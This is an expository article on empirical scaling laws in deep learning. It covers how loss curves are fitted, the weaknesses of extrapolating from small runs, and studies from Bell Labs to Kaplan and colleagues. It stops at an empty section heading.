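# Predicting the returns to scale in deep learning: empirical scaling-law studies and their methodological weaknesses

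## What a scaling law is and how one is fitted

In deep learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers train a series of fairly small models, measure the error of each, and fit a curve to the measurements. They then extend the curve to models that would be too expensive to train as an experiment. The curve usually passes close to the measured points, but whether it also predicts the results of much larger runs depends partly on two choices that are easy to overlook, the equation and the method of fitting it.

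### Loss, size, data and compute

The error is usually a *loss*, the model's average prediction error on test data. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss is the cross-entropy per token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the test text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 per cent.

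N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens or examples. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and for language models it is about 6ND. For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter to compute its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared 6ND with a detailed FLOP count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of at most 10 per cent.

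A *learning curve* is the measured error at several amounts of training data, or at several values of another scale variable. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) split a shuffled data set into pieces, each roughly twice the size of the one before, then trained models on each piece and scored them all on the same validation set. A training curve, by contrast, follows one model through a single training run on one data set.

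### What rests on the curve

A fitted learning curve can also be used to estimate how much data is needed to reach a target error. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) does this for several applications, each with its own target. Language tasks needed the most data because their errors fell most slowly as data grew. Hestness and colleagues had already proposed using learning curves this way to decide whether to enlarge a data set and how much computing capacity to build.

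Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, state that if the part of the loss above its floor falls as x^(-α), halving that part takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource x. With α = 0.3, the multiple is about 10. It is about 320 with α = 0.12 and 1,024 with α = 0.1, so a modest error in the exponent produces a large error in the estimate of the resources needed.

The pressing decision in training a large language model is how large to make it. Developers usually know their compute budget in advance (so many chips for so many weeks) and, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, can typically train the large model only once. The same budget can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on many. Developers have to choose before the run starts, and small runs are their main evidence.

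### The basic equations

The simplest functional form, meaning the equation chosen before fitting, is the pure power law:

L(x) = b·x^(-c)

Here x is any one of N, D or C, b sets the height of the curve, and the exponent c sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. With c = 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in x cuts the loss by half. The formula implies that the loss approaches zero as x grows.

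Real losses cannot behave like that for ever. Text is not fully predictable, and test sets contain wrong labels. The usual remedy is a constant:

L(x) = E + b·x^(-c)

E is the *irreducible loss*, the value that the curve approaches at infinite scale. The excess L − E now follows a power law, so each doubling of scale improves L by a smaller percentage as the curve nears E.

Even this form covers only part of a typical learning curve, which Hestness and colleagues divide into three regions. In the first, the model has very little data and does no better than guessing, so the curve is flat. Their image classifiers, which chose among 1,000 kinds of object, stayed near the cross-entropy of guessing (6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000) until they had roughly 25 training images per class. In the second, the power-law region, the error falls predictably as data is added. In the third, the curve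 flattens again at the irreducible error. Hestness and colleagues saw this last plateau only in toy problems, never in their real applications, so for them the irreducible error was an extrapolation too.

In *Scaling laws literature review*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos (2023) gives a similar description for model size and compute as well as data. Villalobos finds that a basic power law models the middle region well but not the bends at either end. Some later forms, such as M4, add parameters for those bends. Researchers who fit the simpler equations need to exclude points from the guessing plateau, which means deciding where it ends.

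When model size and data both vary, the most common equation is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues used:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They interpret E as the loss of an ideal predictor, which for language would be the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Villalobos notes that Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted the same sum in 2020.

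Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted this equation to data recovered from a figure in the Hoffmann paper and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, those values give a size term and a data term of about 0.08 each. E, which nobody measures directly, makes up the other 92 per cent of the predicted loss.

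The equation also settles the split of a compute budget. Replace D with C/(6N), so that only N is free, and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. The condition is αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and it follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If the two exponents are equal, a hundredfold budget calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. (Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best size from IsoFLOP curves, which plot loss against model size at fixed compute.)

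The sum, though, is a convenient assumption that makes the benefit of more data the same for small and large models. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that it lacks theoretical support. They fitted a separate learning curve to each model size on the same recovered data. The data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and the mean squared error was about a sixth of the joint equation's. Separate curves should fit better because they have many more parameters, so this alone does not refute the joint form. A small neural network fitted to the same data also nearly halved the average error on withheld points. However, those points were a random fifth of the data, mostly from inside the measured range, so the test has little bearing on extrapolation.

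### Fitting a straight line to logarithms

Fitting means finding the constants that bring the chosen equation closest to the measured losses. Methods define "closest" differently, and each definition implies an assumption about how the measurements scatter.

The oldest method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the data, which needs no special software. Taking logarithms of both sides of the pure power law gives log L = log b − c·log x, so the slope from an ordinary linear regression of log L on log x estimates −c.

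Least squares on logarithms suits multiplicative errors, whose typical size is a fixed percentage of the loss. Ecologists, who fit power laws to body sizes and metabolic rates, have argued for years about whether the method is sensible. Xiao, White and colleagues (2011), in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, tested it on simulated data with settings taken from 471 published data sets. When the simulated errors were multiplicative, fitting a line to the logarithms gave the better estimate of the exponent in 91 per cent of cases. When the errors were additive, with the same absolute spread everywhere, regression on the untransformed values did better in more than 99 per cent of the cases that could be simulated. The wrong method also gave misleading error bars. In the worst cases, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 20 per cent of the time. The choice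 can change a scientific conclusion, since one method gives an exponent of 0.74 for the metabolic rate of mammals against body mass and the other gives 0.91.

A more serious defect of the straight line for scaling laws is that it omits the irreducible loss, E. A power law plus a constant is curved on logarithmic axes. Its slope at any point is −c·(L − E)/L, which is the true exponent multiplied by the fraction of the loss that is still reducible. Where E makes up two thirds of the loss, a straight line gives a third of the true exponent.

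Barkeshli and colleagues report that leaving out the irreducible loss, E, can easily understate exponents more than twofold. In one of their examples, which uses six models from the openly released Pythia family of language models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, leaving out E changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times worse. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) shows the same effect in a simplified problem where the best achievable error is known, with smaller exponents when that error is not subtracted first. Exponents from studies that include E are therefore not comparable with exponents from studies that omit it. Guessing E, subtracting it and then fitting a line is also unsafe. When the loss L is close to E, L − E is a small difference between two larger numbers, and Barkeshli and colleagues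 warn that the method needs an extremely accurate E, which is often unavailable until someone has fitted the whole curve.

### Nonlinear least squares

The analyst can include E directly by fitting the curved equation as it stands. The analyst starts with a guess at E, b and c, computes the predicted loss for every run, squares the differences from the measured losses and adds them up. An optimization program then adjusts the three constants until the sum stops shrinking. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, names least squares and the general-purpose optimization algorithm BFGS as the most common tools.

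This method, when applied to untransformed losses, suits errors that are additive, independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for small and large runs. For language-model losses between 2 and 5, the difference between absolute and relative error is modest. It matters a great deal for error rates that fall a hundredfold across the data, because the small models then dominate the sum and the large models, which are closest to the scale being forecast, have little effect on the fit.

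Squaring also gives great weight to outliers. A run that misses the curve by ten times as much as another counts a hundred times as much in the fit. Training runs do sometimes go wrong. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, some larger models with very few training tokens per parameter had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models of similar compute. The researchers dropped the five most extreme runs from their main fit.

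### Huber loss from many starting points

Most language-model studies now copy the procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues. It fits a curved equation, measures errors in relative terms and reduces the influence of outliers.

1. For each run, compute the log-residual r, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. For small errors this is the relative error: r = 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1 per cent too high.
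2. Convert each residual into a penalty with the Huber function, which is r²/2 when |r| is at most a threshold δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond it. Small errors count by their square, large ones only in proportion to their size.
3. Add up the penalties and minimize the total with L-BFGS, a version of BFGS that moves downhill using the gradient and an estimate of curvature from its most recent steps.
4. Repeat from many starting points and keep the best result. The total has many valleys, and a downhill method finds only the bottom of the one it starts in.

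Hoffmann and colleagues used five starting values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B, for a total of 4,500 starts. Working with the logarithms of A, B and E keeps all three positive. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of fitting practice, describes a variant that takes less compute. It first computes the penalty at every grid point, then optimizes only from the best.

Fitting with the Huber function implies an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Besiroglu and colleagues write out this distribution, which is bell-shaped in the middle and has tails that fall off exponentially, so large misses are far more likely than under a normal distribution. The parameter δ sets the width of the middle. Hoffmann and colleagues set it to 0.001, so a run that misses by more than a tenth of a per cent already falls in the linear part of the function. They found that larger values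 made the curve follow the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 0.05, fifty times as much, which for most well-behaved runs amounts to ordinary least squares on logarithms. Both choices are defensible, but they give different estimators even though both are called Huber.

Error bars usually come from the bootstrap, which resamples the runs with replacement, refits the equation, and repeats this many times to measure how much the constants vary. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) refits 1,000 such samples, each from the full grid of starting points. The bootstrap measures sensitivity to which runs happen to be in the data. It does not account for a wrong equation or for the choice of which scales to include. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the constants were sensitive to the choice of scales in nearly all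 their fits.

### Two curves that agree until they matter

A small example shows why a close fit is weak evidence for a forecast. Take two curves, each a power law plus a constant:

- Curve 1: L = 2.0 + 1.0·x^(-0.30)
- Curve 2: L = 1.5 + 1.5·x^(-0.1756)

Suppose a laboratory has trained models at scales from x = 1 to x = 10 and wants to predict the loss at x = 1,000. The last column of the table shows a pure power law, 3.0·x^(-0.079), drawn through the two ends of the measured range.

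| x | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 2.74 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 2.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 1.95 | 1.74 |

*In-sample fit* is how closely a curve matches the runs used to estimate it. Curves 1 and 2 meet at both ends of the measured range and differ by at most about 0.65 per cent in between. If repeated training runs scatter by half a per cent, a handful of measurements will not be enough to distinguish the curves. *Out-of-sample prediction* is how closely a curve matches runs not used in the fit, usually larger ones. At x = 1,000 the two curves differ by about 0.18, or roughly 9 per cent. The *extrapolation factor* is the scale of the predicted run divided by the largest scale in the fit, here 1,000/10 = 100.

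The disagreement is larger when measured in resources. Curve 2 reaches a loss of 2.13 at about x = 145, with about a seventh of the resources Curve 1 needs. Curve 2 also falls below 2.0 at about x = 520, while Curve 1 never reaches 2.0, however large x becomes. The pure power law has an exponent about a quarter of Curve 1's and stays within 1.2 per cent of Curve 1 over the measured range, yet it predicts the lowest loss of the three at x = 1,000.

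The example is deliberately extreme, since its measurements span only a factor of ten. At x = 100 the first two curves are almost 4 per cent apart, and a run there would probably distinguish them. But the problem also occurs with real data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the two-variable equation to four sets of training runs from the literature, using the Huber procedure with 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two forecasts by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

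Part of that spread reflects poor optimization. The total penalty of the standard fits was between 2 and 180 per cent above the true minimum, so many other curves could fit equally well. Better optimization would narrow the spread but might not eliminate it. In a synthetic data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that differed by a factor of about 75 in compute at the same distance, although both had a penalty within 1 per cent of the minimum.

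## Learning-curve studies before 2020

Two curves can fit the same small training runs but predict different results for a large one. The direct way to choose between them is to do the large run and compare. Researchers did this with fitted learning curves as early as 1993, for networks that read handwritten digits. Over the next 25 years, researchers mostly varied the amount of training data rather than the size of the model, and their checks on the forecasts ranged from careful to non-existent.

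### Choosing a classifier from small training sets

At AT&T Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s, training one network on the full collection of digits could take three weeks. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) warned in *Learning Curves* that saving time by training every candidate design on a small sample and keeping the most accurate can pick the wrong one. The more accurate of two classifiers trained on 10,000 examples may be the less accurate when both are trained on more than 15,000. Learning curves often cross in this way. Viering and Loog (2021), in their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, cite a comparison of two standard methods whose curves crossed on 15 of 36 data sets.

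Cortes and colleagues therefore measured each candidate at several small training sizes and extrapolated a power law plus a constant. They had a neat way of finding the constant. As the training set grows, the test error falls towards a limit a. The error on the training examples themselves rises towards the same limit, because the classifier can no longer memorize them all. If both approach the limit at the same rate, then for D training examples:

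test error = a + b/D^α

training error = a − b/D^α

The sum of the two errors is 2a at every D, and their difference is 2b/D^α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Fitting straight lines to the sum and the difference therefore gives all three constants without first guessing the limit. The method needs a task that the classifier cannot fit perfectly. A network large enough to memorize its training set has a training error near zero at every D, so the sum gives no information about the limit.

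The main test used a modified version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network. From three measurements on part of the data, Cortes and colleagues predicted that the new network's error on the full 60,000 digits would be less than half that of the original. They then trained it on the full set, and the measured error was close to the prediction. The largest of the three measurements apparently used about 12,000 digits, so the prediction would have extrapolated by a factor of five. The test was a single run, and the paper plots the predicted and measured errors without stating the difference between them. Still, the test was out of sample, and the forecast was relevant to a real decision about whether to use three weeks of computing time.

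### A billion words without a formula

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four simple learning methods to choose the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the correct answers, so the examples needed no manual labelling. They trained each method on growing portions of a billion-word corpus, a thousand times larger than any previously used for this task. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of corpus size and was still rising at a billion words, but they fitted no equation to the results.

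That line cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. The remaining errors suggest that these particular methods would level off below that. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. They judged that 42 per cent of these errors came from contexts too ambiguous for the features the method used, where more text would not help.

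The companion paper also shows the risk of extrapolating by eye. On a linear axis, an initial curve that ended at one million words seemed to level off, which could wrongly suggest that little remained to be gained. A very simple method that only stored neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Results from the first million words would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a method or a data budget. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, replied that size alone was not enough, because for some words even simple frequency estimates had not settled after a billion words.

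### Planning sample sizes in medicine

In medicine, an extra training example may require another patient or more of an expert's time, so forecasting the benefit of more data was a goal in itself. *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data* (Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues, 2003) studied eight cancer problems in which a classifier uses the activity of thousands of genes. Five involved identifying the type of tissue or tumour, and three involved predicting the outcome of treatment.

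For each training size, they split the samples at random 50 times and averaged the error. They then trained the same classifier on shuffled labels and dropped any training size at which the real classifier did not clearly beat the shuffled ones. This is a principled way to find where the classifier starts to do better than chance, which later researchers often judged by eye. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the remaining points.

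Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method by extrapolating the curve to almost the full data set and comparing the predicted error with the leave-one-out error, which comes from training on all samples but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for every sample. For tissue and tumour type, the predictions were off by between less than 1 and 5.6 percentage points. For the three treatment-outcome problems, the predicted error was 6 to 9 points too high. The classifier needed 45 to 65 patients to beat chance in these three problems, so most or all of the fitted points lay on the plateau, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledged that their data sets were too small for the method.

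The test was mild because it extrapolated by factors of only about 1.1 to 2 and used the same samples for fitting and checking. The measured error rates were also imprecise. An error rate of 22 per cent measured on 60 patients has a standard error of about 5 points, so even the 7.6-point miss on brain tumours could be partly due to chance. The most important forecasts, for 400 samples, went beyond the available data.

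Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, tested the idea much more systematically. They used two sets of sentences from hospital discharge summaries, labelled by smoking status, and a public set of waveforms. Combining these three datasets with four ways of choosing which examples to label next gave 12 learning curves, measured at every 16 examples. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the first five points of each curve and predicted all the later points, then repeated this with one more point in the fit each time, for a total of 568 fits.

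They also gave more weight to larger training sizes, because those points are closer to the part of the curve being predicted. Average prediction errors for the 12 curves ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.3 to 2.6 for the unweighted fitting that Mukherjee and colleagues had used. The worst weighted fit missed by 11 points. Bringing the error below one point took between 80 and 560 labelled examples, depending on the curve.

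These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Each point on the curves is an average over 100 repetitions, so the curves are far smoother than the one a hospital would get from a single round of labelling. The 568 fits also overlap heavily and come from only three data sets, so the reported significance levels, some as extreme as 10^-44, overstate the evidence for weighting. But the design was sound, and it explicitly separated the points used for fitting from the later points used for checking.

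Not every study that adopted the method kept the check. *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of Hematologic Diseases in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2019) estimates that more than 553 training samples would be needed for 85 per cent accuracy, and supports this by citing how closely the fitted curve matches the measured points, which is in-sample fit.

### The exponents of classical theory

Classical theory usually gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1. For example, an estimate of a coin's probability of heads from D flips has an average absolute error proportional to 1/√D, an exponent of 1/2, and an average squared error proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1. According to Viering and Loog, Amari and Murata showed that a model with d parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood to D examples, has an expected cross-entropy about d/(2D) above the best possible value if the model has the right form, which is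 also an exponent of 1. Cortes and colleagues cited theory that allowed exponents from 1/2 to 1 and found that their digit classifiers agreed with it, with harder tasks giving smaller exponents.

Smaller exponents appeared well before deep learning, though. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted average learning curves with exponents from 0.07, for breast cancer outcomes, to 0.70. The lowest value might have been noise, given how few patients there were, but low exponents from training sets of millions of examples were harder to dismiss.

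### Hestness and colleagues: four domains

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu were the first to measure learning curves for deep networks across many applications. Their experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

| Task | Networks | Training data | Error measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | LSTM with attention | up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | wrong tokens | 0.128 |
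| Predicting the next word | LSTM, recurrent highway network | 0.1 to 40% of a billion-word corpus | cross-entropy | 0.066–0.070 |
| Predicting the next character | recurrent highway network | 0.01 to 4% of the same corpus | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Image classification | ResNet | 1 to 800 images in each of 1,000 classes | wrong first guess | 0.309 |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2, attention model | parts of 11,940 hours of speech | wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 |

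LSTMs and recurrent highway networks read a sequence one step at a time. ResNets are deep image-recognition networks.

Halving the error takes four times as much data if the exponent is 1/2 and about 36,000 times as much if it is 0.066, assuming the pure power law holds over that range.

The exponent also depends on how errors are counted and how the curve is fitted. The same image classifiers gave 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when any of the first five guesses could be right. For translation, Hestness and colleagues first fixed the network size and fitted a power law plus a constant, as theory suggests, and obtained exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 for two sizes. The 0.128 in the table comes from taking the best network at each data size and fitting a pure power law. Part of the gap between theory and deep learning therefore reflects a difference in what people were measuring.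 But even the larger values fall short of 1/2, and no theory of the time accounted for them. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, a 2021 thesis, credits work after 2019 with a rigorous account of the power-law dependence, but notes that this work leaves the plateau at low error unexplained.

The study's most influential claim was that better architectures shift the curve down without making it steeper. Four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5 per cent worse than two-layer ones at predicting words, but gained proportionally as much from more data. Switching the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters, lowered the character-prediction curve by about 5 per cent and left its slope almost unchanged. The two speech systems had nearly identical exponents despite considerable differences in design.

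The evidence for this is narrower than the claim. Only the language and speech experiments compared different kinds of architecture, and all of those were recurrent networks. Small changes in slope are also hard to detect. The exponents for the two kinds of word model were 0.066 and 0.070. Across the 400-fold range of data, that difference would change the ratio of their losses by about 2.4 per cent, more than the 1.5 per cent that counted as a shift. Shifts also matter when the curve is so flat. At an exponent of 0.094, a 5 per cent lower loss is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much data.

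Hestness and colleagues used the word "predictable" in their title, but they did not fit a curve to the smaller training sets and then test it on a larger one. Near the top of their range, the word models began to drift above the trend line at 10 per cent of the corpus and the character models at 2 per cent. They took this as a sign of poor tuning, searched harder for good batch sizes and learning rates, and closed much of the gap. For translation, they attributed a similar drift to difficult optimization and insufficient model capacity, and said that a longer search would bring the results closer to the line.

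They may well have been right, since retuning did help. But the procedure makes the power law hard to refute, because a result on the line counts as confirmation, while a result above it leads to more tuning, which can stop once the line is reached. A fair test would have required fixing the tuning effort in advance, or at least tuning the small runs equally hard.

Viering and Loog instead criticize the study for neither comparing the power law with other equations nor measuring the quality of the fit. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. In one study of decision trees that they review, an exponential plus a constant fitted best on 64 data sets and a power law plus a constant on 13, but the researchers compared the curves only on the data used to fit them. In another study, which compared extrapolations, the power law plus a constant did best overall. A power law also did best on 30 early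 learning curves for machine translation. It was a reasonable first choice for deep networks, but nobody had yet tested it against other equations there. In 2019, Hestness and colleagues again projected their curves, this time to human-level targets.

### Rosenfeld and colleagues: fitting small, predicting large

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, supplied the missing test. They also let model size and data vary together, where earlier studies had mostly followed one or the other. Their starting observation was that a larger model helps only until the data becomes the limit, and more data helps only until the model does. The simplest function with both properties is a sum:

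u = b/N^α + 1/D^β + c

This is, up to a change of units, the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues later made standard for language models. Rosenfeld and colleagues added a second step to cover the guessing plateau. If ε₀ is the error of random guessing, the predicted error is:

error = ε₀ · u / √(u² + η²)

When the model or the data set is tiny, u is much larger than η and the error is close to ε₀. When u is much smaller than η, the error is nearly proportional to u and follows the power laws. The constant η sets where the transition between the two occurs. The researchers chose this form of transition for convenience and claimed no theoretical basis for it.

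The researchers trained networks on six image data sets and three collections of text. The image sets ranged from ImageNet, with 1.2 million pictures, to a texture collection of 5,640. The text came from news articles and Wikipedia, with up to 100 million words. For each data set they trained 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size, varying model size mostly by changing the network's width. Within each set of experiments they kept the learning rate and other training settings the same at every scale. This probably reduced accuracy somewhat in the largest runs, but it prevented them from tuning individual runs to fit the curve.

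In the first check, they withheld a random tenth of the combinations at a time. Average errors were below 1 per cent, with a standard deviation below 5 per cent. Most of the withheld points had neighbours on all sides, so the check mostly tested interpolation.

In the second check, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested extrapolation. They fitted the function only to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and predicted the results of runs that were larger in both respects. The largest run therefore used about 128 times the compute of any run in the fit. On ImageNet the predictions were off by 4.5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 per cent. On WikiText-103, the largest text collection, the average was 0.5 per cent and the standard deviation 1.7 per cent. These are relative errors, so if the true error rate were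 30 per cent, a prediction off by 4.5 per cent would miss it by 1.35 percentage points.

This was a strong result for 2019, with some qualifications. The averages are of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the standard deviation is a better guide to the accuracy of a single forecast. Cross-entropy on WikiText-103 also varies much less than the error rate on ImageNet, so a small percentage error is easier to achieve. Each of the two main tests covered only six larger combinations, all of which the researchers had already trained. They designed the equation after looking at results across all scales, including the large runs they later excluded from the fit.

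Rosenfeld and colleagues also repeated the extrapolation from many cut-off points on every data set, which showed where the method fails. Its predictions were poor on the three smallest image data sets when the fitted runs were still close to random guessing, and unstable when there were hardly more runs than constants to estimate. Otherwise, the prediction errors were usually a few per cent. On one of the small data sets, the test error rose again slightly for the largest models. The equation cannot reproduce this rise because its predicted error never increases with N or D.

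The fitted constants are less reliable than the predictions. On four of the six image data sets, the estimated error floor was almost zero, probably because the runs did not extend far enough to reveal one. The data exponent for ImageNet was 0.75, whereas Hestness and colleagues had found 0.309 for the same error measure on the same data set. The two exponents are not comparable, because only the fit that gave 0.75 includes a floor and the studies also treated model size and tuning differently.

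Rosenfeld and colleagues used the same equation to derive the combination of model size and data that reaches a given error with the least compute. Hoffmann and colleagues answered the equivalent question for language models three years later.

Medical and deep-learning research on learning curves had little contact. Mukherjee and colleagues built on the method from Bell Laboratories, and Figueroa and colleagues built on both, but neither Hestness and colleagues nor Rosenfeld and colleagues cite any of the three. That might excuse a deep-learning researcher in 2017 for not knowing that people routinely checked such curves on larger samples. The excuse is weaker for the language-model studies that followed from 2020, because a deep-learning study published by September 2019 had already fitted a curve to small runs, on text as well as images, and reported the error in its predictions for large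 runs.

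## Training grids for language models

Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their equation to small runs and tested it on larger ones, but the two studies that most influenced large language models used nearly all their runs for the fit. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 each trained a grid of models, varying the number of parameters and the amount of text, and used the fitted curves to recommend how to allocate much larger compute budgets. Their recommendations differed. The best-known test of each study was a single very large model, GPT-3 for OpenAI's and Chinchilla for DeepMind's.

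### Three power laws from one grid

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers (the type of network used in GPT-3 and its successors) ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The full collection had 23 billion tokens, and the smallest subset had 22 million. A standard run took 250,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, or nearly six passes through the full collection.

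"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" excluded the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, from the parameter count N. With this definition, the losses of models of different depths fell on a single curve when plotted against N. The shape of the network otherwise mattered little, and varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few per cent.

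They fitted a separate pure power law for each resource, using runs in which the other two did not limit performance. The last column below shows how much more of the resource would halve the loss if the law held that far.

| Resource | Runs used | Fitted loss | Multiple needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Models trained nearly to convergence on the full collection | (8.8×10^13/N)^0.076 | 9,100 |
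| Tokens, D | One model of about 700 million parameters on subsets, stopped when its test loss stopped falling | (5.4×10^13/D)^0.095 | 1,500 |
| Compute, C | The best model size at each budget | (3.1×10^8/C)^0.050 | 1 million |

Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64×10^19 FLOPs. The runs all used one batch size (the number of tokens processed per update), so Kaplan and colleagues corrected the compute exponent by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with a smaller, more compute-efficient batch. Without the correction, the exponent is 0.057. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the corrected and uncorrected exponents give losses about 10 per cent apart.

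All three laws describe the runs used to fit them. The researchers fitted the size law without single-layer networks and without the largest models, which had not finished training. They say that the trend extrapolates well to the omitted models but give no figure for the error. They compared the power law with a logarithm by eye and preferred the power law. They cite a similar equation from Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose paper appeared after they had completed their own work, but they did not run an extrapolation test like the one in that paper.

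### A joint equation with no floor

For runs limited by both model size and data, Kaplan and colleagues used one equation:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

The fitted values are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4×10^13 and D_c = 1.8×10^13. The equation reduces to the power law in N when data is unlimited, and to the power law in D when model size is unlimited. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues add the two terms, then raise the sum to a power. They chose this form because they expected the extra loss from limited data to shrink as 1/D when D is large, as sampling noise often does. They called this the most speculative of their three reasons for the equation, and considered the close fit a better argument for it.

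The fit was close except on the smallest subset, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates. According to the equation, the penalty for limited data depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid overfitting. This rule applies to models that train on the same text until they stop improving, and it does not determine how to divide a compute budget.

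None of these equations includes a term for irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that text is not fully predictable and that the curves must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of leveling in their runs. A pure power law therefore summarized their data reasonably well but was riskier to extrapolate from.

### The advice to favour larger models

The study's most influential result was its rule for allocating compute. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. Training should stop when the loss is still about 10 per cent above its converged value. Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which data grows faster than model size.

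The rule seems to contradict the separate laws. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exponent for data is larger than the exponent for parameters, so more data should reduce the loss faster. The explanation is that the two results concern different kinds of run. The law for D comes from models that reread a limited text until they stop improving. A run with a fixed compute budget can read fresh text throughout, and its length matters through the number of updates, S. For such runs Kaplan and colleagues fitted:

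L(N,S) = (6.5×10^13/N)^0.077 + (2,100/S)^0.76

The second term falls so fast that further updates soon bring little benefit and enlarging the model works better. With a fixed batch size, these exponents would make the best N grow as C^0.91. But the most efficient batch size increases as the loss falls, so some of the extra compute has to go into larger batches. This reduces the exponent to 0.71, close to the 0.73 that the researchers read directly from their runs. Both numbers come from the same grid, so their agreement is only an in-sample consistency check, although the researchers present it as confirmation of a prediction.

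The exponent is also hard to measure, because the loss changes very little around the best size. By the fitted equations, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. With a compute exponent of 0.05, an extra 20 per cent of compute lowers the loss by about 1 per cent, or 0.02 to 0.03 at typical values. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between repeated runs at 0.02 in one place and 0.05 in another. Researchers therefore need measurements with very little noise to find the best size, although developers lose little by missing it.

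Several laboratories followed the advice. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, cites this advice as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The later MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

### Trends that contradict each other

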